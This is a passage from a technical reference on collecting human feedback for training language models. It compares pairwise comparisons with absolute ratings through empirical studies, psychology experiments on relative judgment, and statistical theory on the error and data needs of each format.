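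Comparing was faster in every task in both versions. But the times are for whole tasks, and the comparing group may have given fewer answers because it saw the questions in pairs. The table therefore doesn't show how much faster a single comparison is than a single score.

### Why ratings need not contain more information

In symbols, the data-processing inequality for this case is

$$I(\text{truth};\,\text{comparison}) \;\le\; I(\text{truth};\,\text{ratings})$$

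where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. The inequality holds if the comparison depends on the truth only through the ratings. If that were how people compared circles, direct comparisons would contain as many errors as converted scores. They contained about a third as many.

The theorem is still true, but its premise fails because a worker looking at two circles can use information that the two separate estimates have lost. If both answers are equally likely and errors are symmetric, a choice with a 6% error rate carries about 0.67 bits of information about which circle is larger, compared with about 0.32 bits at an 18% error rate.

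The experiment shows that mathematics alone can't settle the question in favour of scores. It doesn't show that a comparison is more informative than two scores, because its figures cover only the order of the circles, and the original scores also give an estimate of how much larger one circle is.

The extra errors can't come from some workers being more generous than others either. The researchers converted scores into comparisons using two answers from the same worker, so a habit of guessing high would cancel out. The two answers were also consecutive, so the worker's standards had little time to change. Rounding and fresh error in each estimate are more likely causes.

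Shah and colleagues then tested which method gives better estimates once several people's answers are combined. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and a model with normally distributed errors to the scores, and repeated this 100 times. Among the three suitable tasks, comparisons had the lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but the results varied so much between repetitions that the two methods effectively tied. Before measuring the error, the researchers rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. This removed the zero point and the unit of measurement, which only scores supply.

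They also measured how well the estimates reproduced the true order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Comparisons did better than ratings on all three tasks, with 0.277 against 0.129 for spelling, 0.547 against 0.085 for distances and 0.513 against 0.304 for notes. Without ties, tau equals one minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That is much closer to the 2014 error rate for scored distances than to the revised 20%, yet *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* repeats the 0.085. The distance result is the least trustworthy of the three until someone reanalyses the data, which the researchers have made public.

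### Judging sentences and words

Judging prose is very different from estimating miles. *RankME* (Novikova and colleagues, 2018) tested three rating methods on sentences that three computer systems had written from structured data. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 sentences per system. The first method was an ordinary six-point scale. In the second, magnitude estimation, workers saw a reference sentence with a fixed score and scored other sentences relative to it, so one that seemed twice as good got twice the score. The third, RankME, added a ranking of all the systems' sentences.

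Workers judged how natural each sentence was, how much of the required information it gave, and its overall quality. Some judged all three in one task, while others judged each in a separate task. The table shows the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The first number is for the combined task and the second is for the separate tasks.

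| Criterion | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 / 0.12 | −0.03 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.42 |
| Quality | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.82 |

With separate tasks, RankME had the highest agreement on every criterion. But for overall quality, separating the tasks raised agreement on the six-point scale from 0.02 to 0.41, and then switching to RankME raised it to 0.68, a smaller gain. In the combined task, the six-point scale had the highest agreement of the three methods on informativeness. A worker can check whether a sentence includes the required facts without seeing another sentence, so a relative method adds little.

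Workers using RankME still gave numbers, so it isn't a pure test of comparison. Novikova and colleagues also reduced those numbers to wins, losses and ties, and ranked the systems from these using TrueSkill, an algorithm designed for ranking video game players. The three systems came out in the same order as with the full data. This gives some support for recording only the winner, but the evidence is limited because three systems have only six possible orders.

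In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. One method was a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. In the other, best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. If a worker picks A as the most positive and D as the most negative, those two choices determine the order of every pair except B and C, which is five of the six pairs.

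Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 answers with each method, split each set into random halves, and checked how closely the scores from the two halves matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers to reach 0.95, but each of its answers involves four terms, so workers had to look at each term about 12 times, against 10 times for ratings. It therefore saves time only if judging four terms together takes less than about three times as long as rating one, and the researchers didn't measure the effort.

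The advantage of best-worst scaling is harder to explain away for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong". For these phrases, the correlation between halves was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Under a standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, four times as many ratings would raise 0.17 only to about 0.45. There were only 83 such phrases, but they are the most complicated items in the set, and a chatbot's answer is even more complicated.

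Kiritchenko and Mohammad say they measured whether the results repeat, not whether they are right, since nobody knows the true positivity of a phrase. With all the data, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.93, so a developer who could afford 20 ratings of every phrase would get much the same order with either method.

### Why ratings drift

Workers in the same study rated 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the second rating was different, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes became more common as the interval grew. This is scale drift, where a worker's idea of what deserves a 2 or a 3 changes over time. A comparison doesn't require the worker to remember a scale. But the repeat test covered only ratings, so it doesn't show how often workers would have changed their minds about comparisons.

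Psychologists have studied the difficulty of judging items on an absolute scale since the 1950s, usually with very simple stimuli. In an absolute identification experiment, people learn a number for each of several tones, then hear one tone and try to give its number. They do surprisingly badly. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people could tell two neighbouring stimuli apart almost perfectly when those were the only two, but confused them much more often when they were part of a larger set. Once neighbouring tones are easy to distinguish, spacing them further apart barely helps.

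The errors also depend on what came before. People judge a tone to be closer to the previous one than it really is, and further from those they heard earlier. To explain this, Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no lasting memory of absolute loudness or pitch, so they judge how far the current tone is from the last one and add this to the last correct answer, which the experimenter has just told them. On this account, a rating is itself a comparison with the previous item.

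If the same is true of annotators, a mediocre response would get a different score after a brilliant one than after a terrible one. Showing two responses side by side would replace an accidental reference point with one the developer chose. The influence of the previous response might also explain some of the extra error in converted scores, because pulling each estimate towards the previous one makes the difference between them smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

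Other psychologists dispute the mechanism. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people became more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and that the model could predict this only by getting other effects wrong. In *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart argues that the model does predict the improvement with better parameter estimates, but concedes that it underestimates its size. In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) asked people to report the jump from one line length to the next, a judgment the model assumes they make all the time. People were bad at it, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in identification. Guest and colleagues conclude that people more likely compare each line with remembered examples.

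The evidence that order affects judgements is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it does. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by Stewart, Brown and Chater, also found strong order effects when people sorted stimuli into categories. But these stimuli are simple, while an essay can be good in many ways, and annotators don't normally learn the correct score after each judgement. The laboratory results make it plausible that ratings of chatbot answers drift, but they don't show by how much.

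### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal". The researchers combined the judgements of three workers for each item, converted the ratings into wins and ties, and checked whether the two methods gave the same verdict. They gave different verdicts for 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps this figure with the one for an AI annotator.)

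That number includes several kinds of mismatch:

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie by both methods | 13.3% |
| Tie by one method, winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most mismatches therefore involve a tie. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (40.8% against 30.9%), partly because about 80% of responses scored above 4, leaving only the top few points of the scale to separate them. When comparing, annotators can still prefer one of two answers that both deserve a 6, as in HelpSteer2-Preference.

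Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the mismatch would have occurred even without a change of method. To estimate how much, we can use a check by Bansal and colleagues. They tested one worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%, so changing the method made about as much difference as changing the worker. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because two groups of three should agree more closely than one person and a group of three. The method may therefore still have a real effect, but a much smaller one than it appears from the 59.4% figure.

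In a further test, workers again rated each response from 1 to 7. The only change from the individual ratings was that they saw two responses together. For 58% of 500 pairs, the verdict implied by these ratings still differed from the one implied by the individual ratings. Workers didn't have to pick a winner, so that requirement can't explain the difference. Seeing the other response may have changed the ratings, or the ratings may simply have been noisy. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second round of individual ratings by new workers.

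GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed for 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Because the same model made both kinds of judgement, differences between annotators can't explain the disagreement. This is only a partial check, since a language model may not be a good guide to how people behave.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the mismatches to annotators attending to different qualities when they rate and when they compare. They asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, those who compared liked a response for being dense with information and found the other dull, while those who rated gave the dense response a lower score and thought it hadn't followed the instructions. The paper's abstract gives the opposite example, in which raters favoured density and comparers favoured accuracy. The explanation may be correct for individual pairs, but these examples don't show a general pattern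 in which qualities annotators favour under each method. Mismatches were also more common when the two responses had similar ratings, which is what ordinary noise would produce.

Ties complicate more recent studies too. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements between any two of the remaining five, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Disagreeing over whether a difference is worth mentioning is milder than a count of mismatches suggests. A form without a tie option hides this kind of disagreement, because people who would have called a tie have to guess.

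Several studies from 2026 favour comparisons for judging things other than chatbot answers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge aesthetic quality by both methods. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Comparing didn't entirely remove personal habits, since some experts never called a tie and others called one for up to a quarter of pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which had eight participants, found comparisons of image captions faster and more consistent than ratings.

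A better method would be most valuable for long expert answers, where the evidence is thinnest. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. Without ratings of the same reports, we can't tell whether comparing helped. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides both comparisons and ratings of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 ratings per answer, so its data could be used to test this directly on a task where many answers are equally valid.

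### When the methods disagree, which is right?

Annotators can agree more often and still be less accurate. Suppose a fluent answer contains a false claim and a clumsy one is correct. If 90% of people choose the fluent answer when they compare, two random annotators agree 82% of the time. If only 60% give it the higher rating, two annotators agree 52% of the time. Comparisons then look much more reliable, even though they favor the wrong answer more often. Five of the tasks that Shah and colleagues used avoid this problem because their answers can be measured, such as the area of a circle, but the studies of sentences, words and chatbot answers have no such check.

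Work on consumer choices shows that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options separately or together. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new, while B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, people who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, while those who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B. Everyone named a price, so the reversal came from seeing the dictionaries together.

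Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many such reversals in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* and suggest that in nearly all judgements, people compare options side by side, evaluate one alone, or do some mix of the two.

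In some cases, joint evaluation is plainly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a dinnerware set with 24 intact pieces valued it more highly than other people valued a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so it could hardly be worth less. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more highly.

Something similar could happen with chatbot answers. An annotator who sees only the answer "Jacob Zuma" may accept it, but one who also sees "Cyril Ramaphosa" knows that at least one answer is wrong and has a reason to check. Omissions should also be easier to notice when another answer includes the missing point.

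But seeing two options together can also mislead people. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that they may give too much weight to a difference that would hardly affect their experience of either option, or that the contrast may distort their judgement. He concludes that neither form of evaluation is reliable in general and that the better choice depends on the purpose. Chatbot users usually read only one answer, so training on comparisons could reward a difference they wouldn't notice, such as a slightly warmer tone.

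Having more people judge the results doesn't settle which kind of feedback is better, because the answer can depend on whether the judges compare or rate. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared the selected responses with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the rating-trained model's and 33.9% for responses chosen without selection by either model. When human judges rated the responses instead, the two models' selections scored almost the same, with the rating-trained model's ahead by less than a point. A more informative test would use responses with known factual errors or measure whether people could complete a task with the answer they received.

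## Theory: when noisy comparisons beat noisy ratings

People often make fewer errors when comparing two items than when rating each one, but a comparison provides less information than two ratings. We can use theory to calculate how much more accurate comparisons must be to make up for the lost detail.

### The cost of recording only the winner

The following calculation is original to this reference but uses only standard statistics. Suppose the true scores of two responses to a prompt differ by a small gap $g$. An annotator's rating of each response is its true score plus independent normal noise with variance $\tau^2$, so the difference between the two ratings has mean $g$ and variance $2\tau^2$. If $n$ annotators rate both responses, the average difference estimates $g$ with variance $2\tau^2/n$.

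Now suppose the annotators report only which response they would have rated higher. The better one wins with probability $\Phi(g/(\tau\sqrt{2}))$, as in Thurstone's Case V, and a developer who knows $\tau$ can convert the observed share of wins back into a gap. For nearly equal responses, the share of wins has variance $1/(4n)$. An error in the share becomes an error in the gap $\sqrt{2\pi}\cdot\tau\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so the variance of the estimated gap is

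$$\frac{1}{4n}\cdot 2\pi\cdot 2\tau^2 \;=\; \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{2\tau^2}{n}$$

Recording only the winner therefore raises the variance by a factor of $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, so about 157 comparisons give as much information about the gap as 100 pairs of ratings. Much of the detail in a noisy rating is noise, so the loss is small relative to the number of bits discarded.

The factor grows with the gap, from about 2.3 when the better response wins 84% of the time to 7.6 when it wins 98% of the time. This matters to a developer who wants to know how much better a response is, but finding out which response is better takes few comparisons when the gap is this large.

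Developers can avoid most of the loss by also asking annotators how much better the winning response is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information. For nearly equal responses, offering four answers (better, slightly better, slightly worse, worse) reduces the factor from 1.57 to about 1.13, if the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" is well placed and annotators apply it consistently.

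So far the comparison has only lost information. It can win if something disturbs the ratings but not the comparison, such as a difference between annotators' scales. Suppose a different annotator rates each response, and each annotator's scale has a random shift with variance $\eta^2$. The difference between the ratings now has variance $2\tau^2 + 2\eta^2$. If one annotator compares both responses, the shift cancels. The comparison gives the better estimate when

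$$2\tau^2 + 2\eta^2 > \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot 2\tau^2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \eta^2 > \left(\frac{\pi}{2}-1\right)\tau^2 \approx 0.57\,\tau^2$$

This condition is fairly easy to meet. If the noise on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of one point, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.76 points are enough.

But one annotator could rate both responses, as in HelpSteer2. Subtracting one rating from the other then cancels the shift, and the variance returns to $2\tau^2/n$, which is lower than the comparison's. Differences in generosity are therefore a reason to give both responses to the same person, but they don't by themselves justify discarding the ratings.

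Comparisons beat that design only if the variance of people's noise when comparing is below $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance in a difference between two ratings. If all pairs in a task were equally hard, the error rates for judging circles (6% when comparing, 17% when scoring) would put the ratio at about 38%, below the threshold, while those for judging ages (13% and 17%) would put it at about 72%, above it. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty.

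### Why the amount of data doesn't decide it

Shah and colleagues asked the same question for any number of items, $d$, and $n$ judgements in total. In their rating model, each item receives $n/d$ ratings with normal noise of variance $\sigma_c^2$. In their comparison model, annotators judge every pair equally often, and normal noise of variance $\sigma_o^2$ is added to the true score gap before its sign determines the choice. The scores average zero, and each lies between $-B$ and $B$ for a known $B$.

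They measured each method by its minimax risk, which is the expected error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. Their first theorem gives the squared error per item when $n$ is large. For ratings it is exactly

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

and for comparisons it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

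The number $\kappa$ is the probability that the best possible item beats the worst, multiplied by the probability that it loses. Like the $\gamma$ in Zhu and colleagues' bound, it is small when the result is nearly certain.

Up to constant factors, the errors from comparisons and ratings both equal the number of items times the noise variance, divided by the sample size. Doubling the data halves both errors, so the method that is more accurate with a thousand judgements per item is still more accurate with a million. This shared scaling was not obvious in advance, since the error from comparisons could have grown faster with the number of items than the error from ratings.

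*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* extends the analysis to a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. For the normal-noise models, it gives a decision rule with two constants, $b_u$ and $b_\ell$, which depend only on $\sigma_o$ and $B$. Comparisons have lower error when $b_u\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and ratings do when $b_\ell\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, measuring the noise, and using it to choose the method. This advice is hard to follow for chatbot responses because they rarely have a known true score.

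### How loose the constants are

The rule does not cover intermediate cases, which include almost every practical case under the published constants. The table shows the factor that multiplies $d\sigma_o^2/n$ when scores lie between −1 and 1. Its last column extends the calculation behind $\pi/2$ to many items and large samples.

| Comparison noise $\sigma_o$ | Proven lower factor | Proven upper factor | Large-sample calculation |
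|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | about 10,000 | 0.79 to 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 84 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

With a comparison noise of 1, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the standard deviation of the rating noise is above 100, on a scale two units long. It guarantees that ratings are better only if their noise is below 0.004. Raising the comparison noise to 10 makes the upper factor much smaller, but it cannot fall below 80, because $\kappa$ is at most one quarter.

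The true factor is far smaller than the upper bound. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports simulations with $B$ and the noise both set to 1, in which the factor ranged from 0 to 9. It leaves the exact boundary between the two methods to future work.

For many nearly equal items, the large-sample factor is $\pi/4$, or about 0.79, so comparisons have lower error than ratings when their noise variance is less than about 1.27 times that of a single rating. If people compared by silently rating each response and subtracting, the comparison noise would have twice the variance of one rating. The error would be $2 \times \pi/4$, or about 1.57, times that of the ratings, which is the factor from the first calculation. The theorem counts one comparison as one judgement, but the annotator has to read two responses. A developer who pays for reading time should weigh $n$ comparisons against up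 to $2n$ ratings.

The error also depends on which pairs annotators compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that the total squared error grows as $d^2/n$ if they compare every pair, or compare one item with each of the others. If they compare only neighbours in a chain (A with B, B with C and so on), it grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$, because errors add up along the chain. The paper gives an exact formula for this dependence, which it proves for comparisons that record a numerical difference and conjectures for those that record only a choice. For ten responses, the formula gives an error 3.7 times as large for the chain as for all pairs, and 1.8 times as large when one response is compared with each of the others. Choosing the best of a few responses, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did, changes the constants but not how the error grows.

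### When the rating scale is bent

Shah and colleagues' theorem assumes that ratings are noisy but unbiased. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies ratings with a bias that more data doesn't remove. In a contextual bandit problem, a program observes a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

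In their model, an annotator who sees a response with true reward $r$ gives the rating $h(r,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average rating, written $\bar h(r)$, always rises with the true reward, so annotators put responses in the right order on average but distort the distances between them. The main example is

$$h(r,\epsilon) = r^2 + r^2\,\epsilon|\epsilon|, \qquad \bar h(r) = r^2$$

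for rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which are hard to tell apart, while 0.9 and 1 become 0.81 and 1. The noise term squares $\epsilon$ and keeps its sign, which makes freak ratings more common than they would be with normal noise.

The learner takes these ratings at face value. It averages the ratings for each response, subtracts a penalty that is larger for responses with few ratings, and picks the response with the highest result. This is a form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues use for comparisons. Ji and colleagues then state three results about how far the chosen response falls short of the best one:

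- If the data are only sure to cover the best response, there are problems in which the expected shortfall stays at a fixed fraction of the reward range.
- If the data cover all responses evenly and the bias is $\bar h(r)=r^2$, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$.
- If people instead make unbiased Bradley-Terry comparisons, a pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$.

Halving an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ takes four times as much data, while halving one that shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ takes sixteen times as much.

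Ji and colleagues recognise that this contest is uneven, because the ratings are biased and the comparisons are not. Their fifth theorem gives both the same bias. Annotators now choose between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, but with $\bar h(r)$ in place of the true reward. Let $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ be the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better response with a given confidence. The theorem states that

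$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the ratings and the average ratings lie between 0 and 1. By this result, ratings need less data whenever $\sigma^2$ is 4 or less. The advantage of comparisons disappears once they have the same bias as the ratings. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people are less biased and less uncertain when they compare.

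### Does the argument hold?

The constant loss in the first result depends on the number of possible responses growing with the data. In their proof, Ji and colleagues use $n$ ratings and $n^2$ possible responses. About half the ratings go to the best response, and the rest are spread so thinly that most inferior responses have no rating and almost none has more than one. Among the thousands with a single rating, noise is likely to have raised at least one score enough to overcome the penalty, which is designed for milder noise. If the set of responses were fixed and each were rated at a steady rate, the average ratings would eventually settle and the learner would find the best response.

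It is realistic for the number of responses to grow with $n$ in language models, since the possible responses to a prompt far outnumber any set of ratings. The theorem for comparisons gives no useful guarantee in that case either, because its bound contains a term proportional to the number of responses divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With $n^2$ responses, that term grows as $n^{1.5}$ and soon exceeds the range of possible rewards. The two theorems therefore don't show that comparisons would succeed on the problem where ratings fail.

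The failure is also specific to one algorithm. In the proof's example, a learner that ignored every response with fewer than ten ratings would almost always pick the best one. Ji and colleagues prove that the original rule works under partial coverage if its penalty fits the true distribution of the noise. They consider it unrealistic to know that distribution, but a developer can discard responses with a single rating without knowing it.

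A more basic problem is that the proof doesn't establish the $n^{-1/4}$ rate. It compares a response with reward 0.5 to one with reward $0.5 + \sigma n^{-1/4}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 ratings, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so the average ratings should be 0.25 and 0.36. The difference of 0.11 is about ten times its standard error, so the learner would almost never choose the wrong response, and more data would make mistakes even rarer.

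The error comes from a technical condition, which requires that

$$\bar h(r_1)-\bar h(r_2) \le C\,\bar h(r_1-r_2)$$

for some constant $C$ and all rewards $r_1 \ge r_2$. Squaring violates it. For rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the left side is 0.0101 and $\bar h(0.01)$ is 0.0001, so $C$ would have to be at least 101, and closer rewards would require an even larger value. Any scale that does meet the condition must rise at least in proportion to the reward near zero, and the theorem's lower bound then shrinks at the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

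A different example does produce the slow rate. Suppose the noise has the same size everywhere and the two responses have rewards of 0 and $g$. Their average ratings are 0 and $g^2$, and the standard error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The learner can tell the responses apart only when $g^2$ is larger than the standard error, so the smallest gap it can detect shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. The bias slows learning here because it makes the rating scale flat near 0, where a small difference in reward barely changes the average rating.

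A squared scale is flattest at the bottom, where it matters least to a developer looking for the best response. At the top, squaring widens the gaps and makes the best responses easier to distinguish. Chatbot ratings are more likely to be flat at the top, since most scores in Bansal and colleagues' data were in the upper half of the scale. If the average rating levels off near the maximum, the slow rate applies to the responses that training has to tell apart. This would be a better argument for comparisons than the one in the proof, provided that people making comparisons don't also miss differences at the top.

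### The exponential constant in the comparison bound

The $n^{-1/2}$ rate for comparisons is a special case of Zhu and colleagues' theorem and comes with a large constant. For $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each and rewards between 0 and $R$, the error bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 2 + e^{R\sqrt{SA}} + e^{-R\sqrt{SA}}$$

With $R=1$ and only 100 prompt-response pairs in total, this factor is about 22,000. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, canceling the factor takes almost 500 million times as much data. A faster rate is of little use if the bound is uninformative for any dataset that anyone could collect.

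Some of this comes from the proof being loose. Two rewards between 0 and $R$ can't differ by more than $R$, however many responses there are, so the square root in the exponent is probably avoidable. But the dependence on $R$ is real, because estimating the gap between two responses requires the worse one to win sometimes, and those wins quickly become rare as the gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is worse by 5 wins about once in 150 comparisons, and one that is worse by 10 wins about once in 22,000.

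*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) found the same exponential growth in the guarantees for existing algorithms that collect comparisons during training. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this growth might be unavoidable. The paper disproves the conjecture with an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose data requirement doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The result shows that exponential growth isn't inherent to learning from comparisons, but it doesn't improve Ji and colleagues' bound, which is for a fixed dataset.

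### Is equal bias also equal noise?

The constant in Ji and colleagues' fifth theorem is also doubtful. Let $g$ now be a small gap between the two average ratings, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability of choosing the wrong response. Standard approximations give

$$n_{\text{pref}} \approx \frac{8\log(1/\delta)}{g^2}, \qquad n_{\text{rate}} \approx \frac{8\,\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)}{g^2}$$

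The ratio is therefore close to $\sigma^2$ rather than below $0.25\sigma^2$, so the two methods break even at a noise variance of 1 instead of 4.

Ratings still seem much better. A variance of 1 means a standard deviation equal to the whole scale, or six points on a scale from 1 to 7, and real annotators are much more consistent than that. If the standard deviation were a fifth of the scale, ratings would need only one twenty-fifth as many judgements.

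This lopsided result comes from assuming that average ratings lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model. Under those assumptions, the best possible response beats the worst possible one only 73% of the time. The theorem therefore allows the noise in ratings to be arbitrarily small but fixes the noise in comparisons at a very high level. The two formats have the same bias but not the same uncertainty, although Ji and colleagues describe them as similar in both.

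When the comparison noise is set equal to the noise in a difference between two ratings, ratings keep only a modest advantage. Measured by the number of responses read, comparisons need about 1.2 times as much data as ratings if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, and 1.57 times as much if it is normal. The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds after these corrections. A bias that affects both formats equally is not a reason to prefer comparisons.

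In the last step of their argument, Ji and colleagues infer that people must be less biased when they compare than when they rate. Their premises are that comparisons have worked well in systems such as InstructGPT and that, under their theory, comparisons would have no advantage if they were as biased and uncertain as ratings. But InstructGPT's success shows only that training on comparisons works, not that the same model would have been worse if trained on ratings from the same people. Even if ratings had produced a worse model, the cause could have been noise, cost or the training loss instead of bias.

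### Coarse scales and unknown thresholds

Ratings also lose information through rounding, even when nobody makes mistakes. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies the coarsest scale, a thumbs up or thumbs down. In its model, all users agree on the order of the items, but each user gives a thumbs up to everything above a personal threshold. Depending on that threshold, a user might approve of nearly everything or almost nothing.

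Such a user can separate two items only if the threshold falls between them. The first user splits the items into an approved group and a rejected group, and each later user may split one of the groups again. Separating items that are very close together can take many users. The expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even for a handful of items, because the smallest gap can be arbitrarily small.

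Villemaud and colleagues therefore ask how many users it takes to rank nearly every item correctly. They measure the error by adding up how many places each item could be out of position in the worst case. When there are many more users than items, and thresholds have the same distribution as item scores, this total is about $2n^2/m$ for $n$ items and $m$ users. With 100 items, it takes about 10,000 users to reduce the total to two places. Sorting the same items by error-free comparisons takes fewer than 700 judgements, since the number needed grows only as $n\log n$.

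The users' thresholds must also lie where the items are. If most chatbot answers are good and most users are easy to please, nearly all the ratings will be a thumbs up, and the users who could separate the best answers will be rare. The penalty for such a mismatch enters the formula as

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{f_X(Y)}{f_Y(Y)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $f_X$ and $f_Y$ are the densities of item scores and thresholds, and $Y$ is a random user's threshold. It equals 1 when the two distributions match and grows without limit as items crowd into a region with few thresholds.

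The advantage of comparisons in the theorem depends heavily on the assumption that any user can order any two items, however close. Real annotators guess when responses are nearly equal, and repeating comparisons of close pairs would cancel much of that advantage. A seven-point scale also gives each user six thresholds instead of one, and a developer with two or four responses per prompt doesn't need a perfect ranking of a hundred. The disadvantage of coarse ratings in the theorem is therefore at the upper end of what to expect in RLHF.

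### Can ratings survive arbitrary scales?

By contrast, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that reviewers' scores contain useful information beyond their order, even if an adversary chooses each reviewer's scale. The proof requires only that every reviewer give better items higher scores. Many researchers had assumed that only the order is useful when scales differ in unknown ways.

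The simplest case has two items and two reviewers, each randomly assigned a different item to score. Neither reviewer compares the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Suppose a harsh reviewer would give the worse item 0.2 and the better one 0.3, while a lenient reviewer would give them 0.7 and 0.9. The scores are 0.9 and 0.2 if the lenient reviewer gets the better item, and 0.7 and 0.3 if the lenient reviewer gets the worse one. The lenient reviewer's item scores higher both times, so picking the item with the higher score is right only half the time. But the gap between the scores is larger when that choice is right (0.7) than when it is wrong (0.4).

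Wang and Shah's method uses the size of the gap. For scores $y_1$ and $y_2$, it picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2}, \qquad\text{for example with}\qquad w(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

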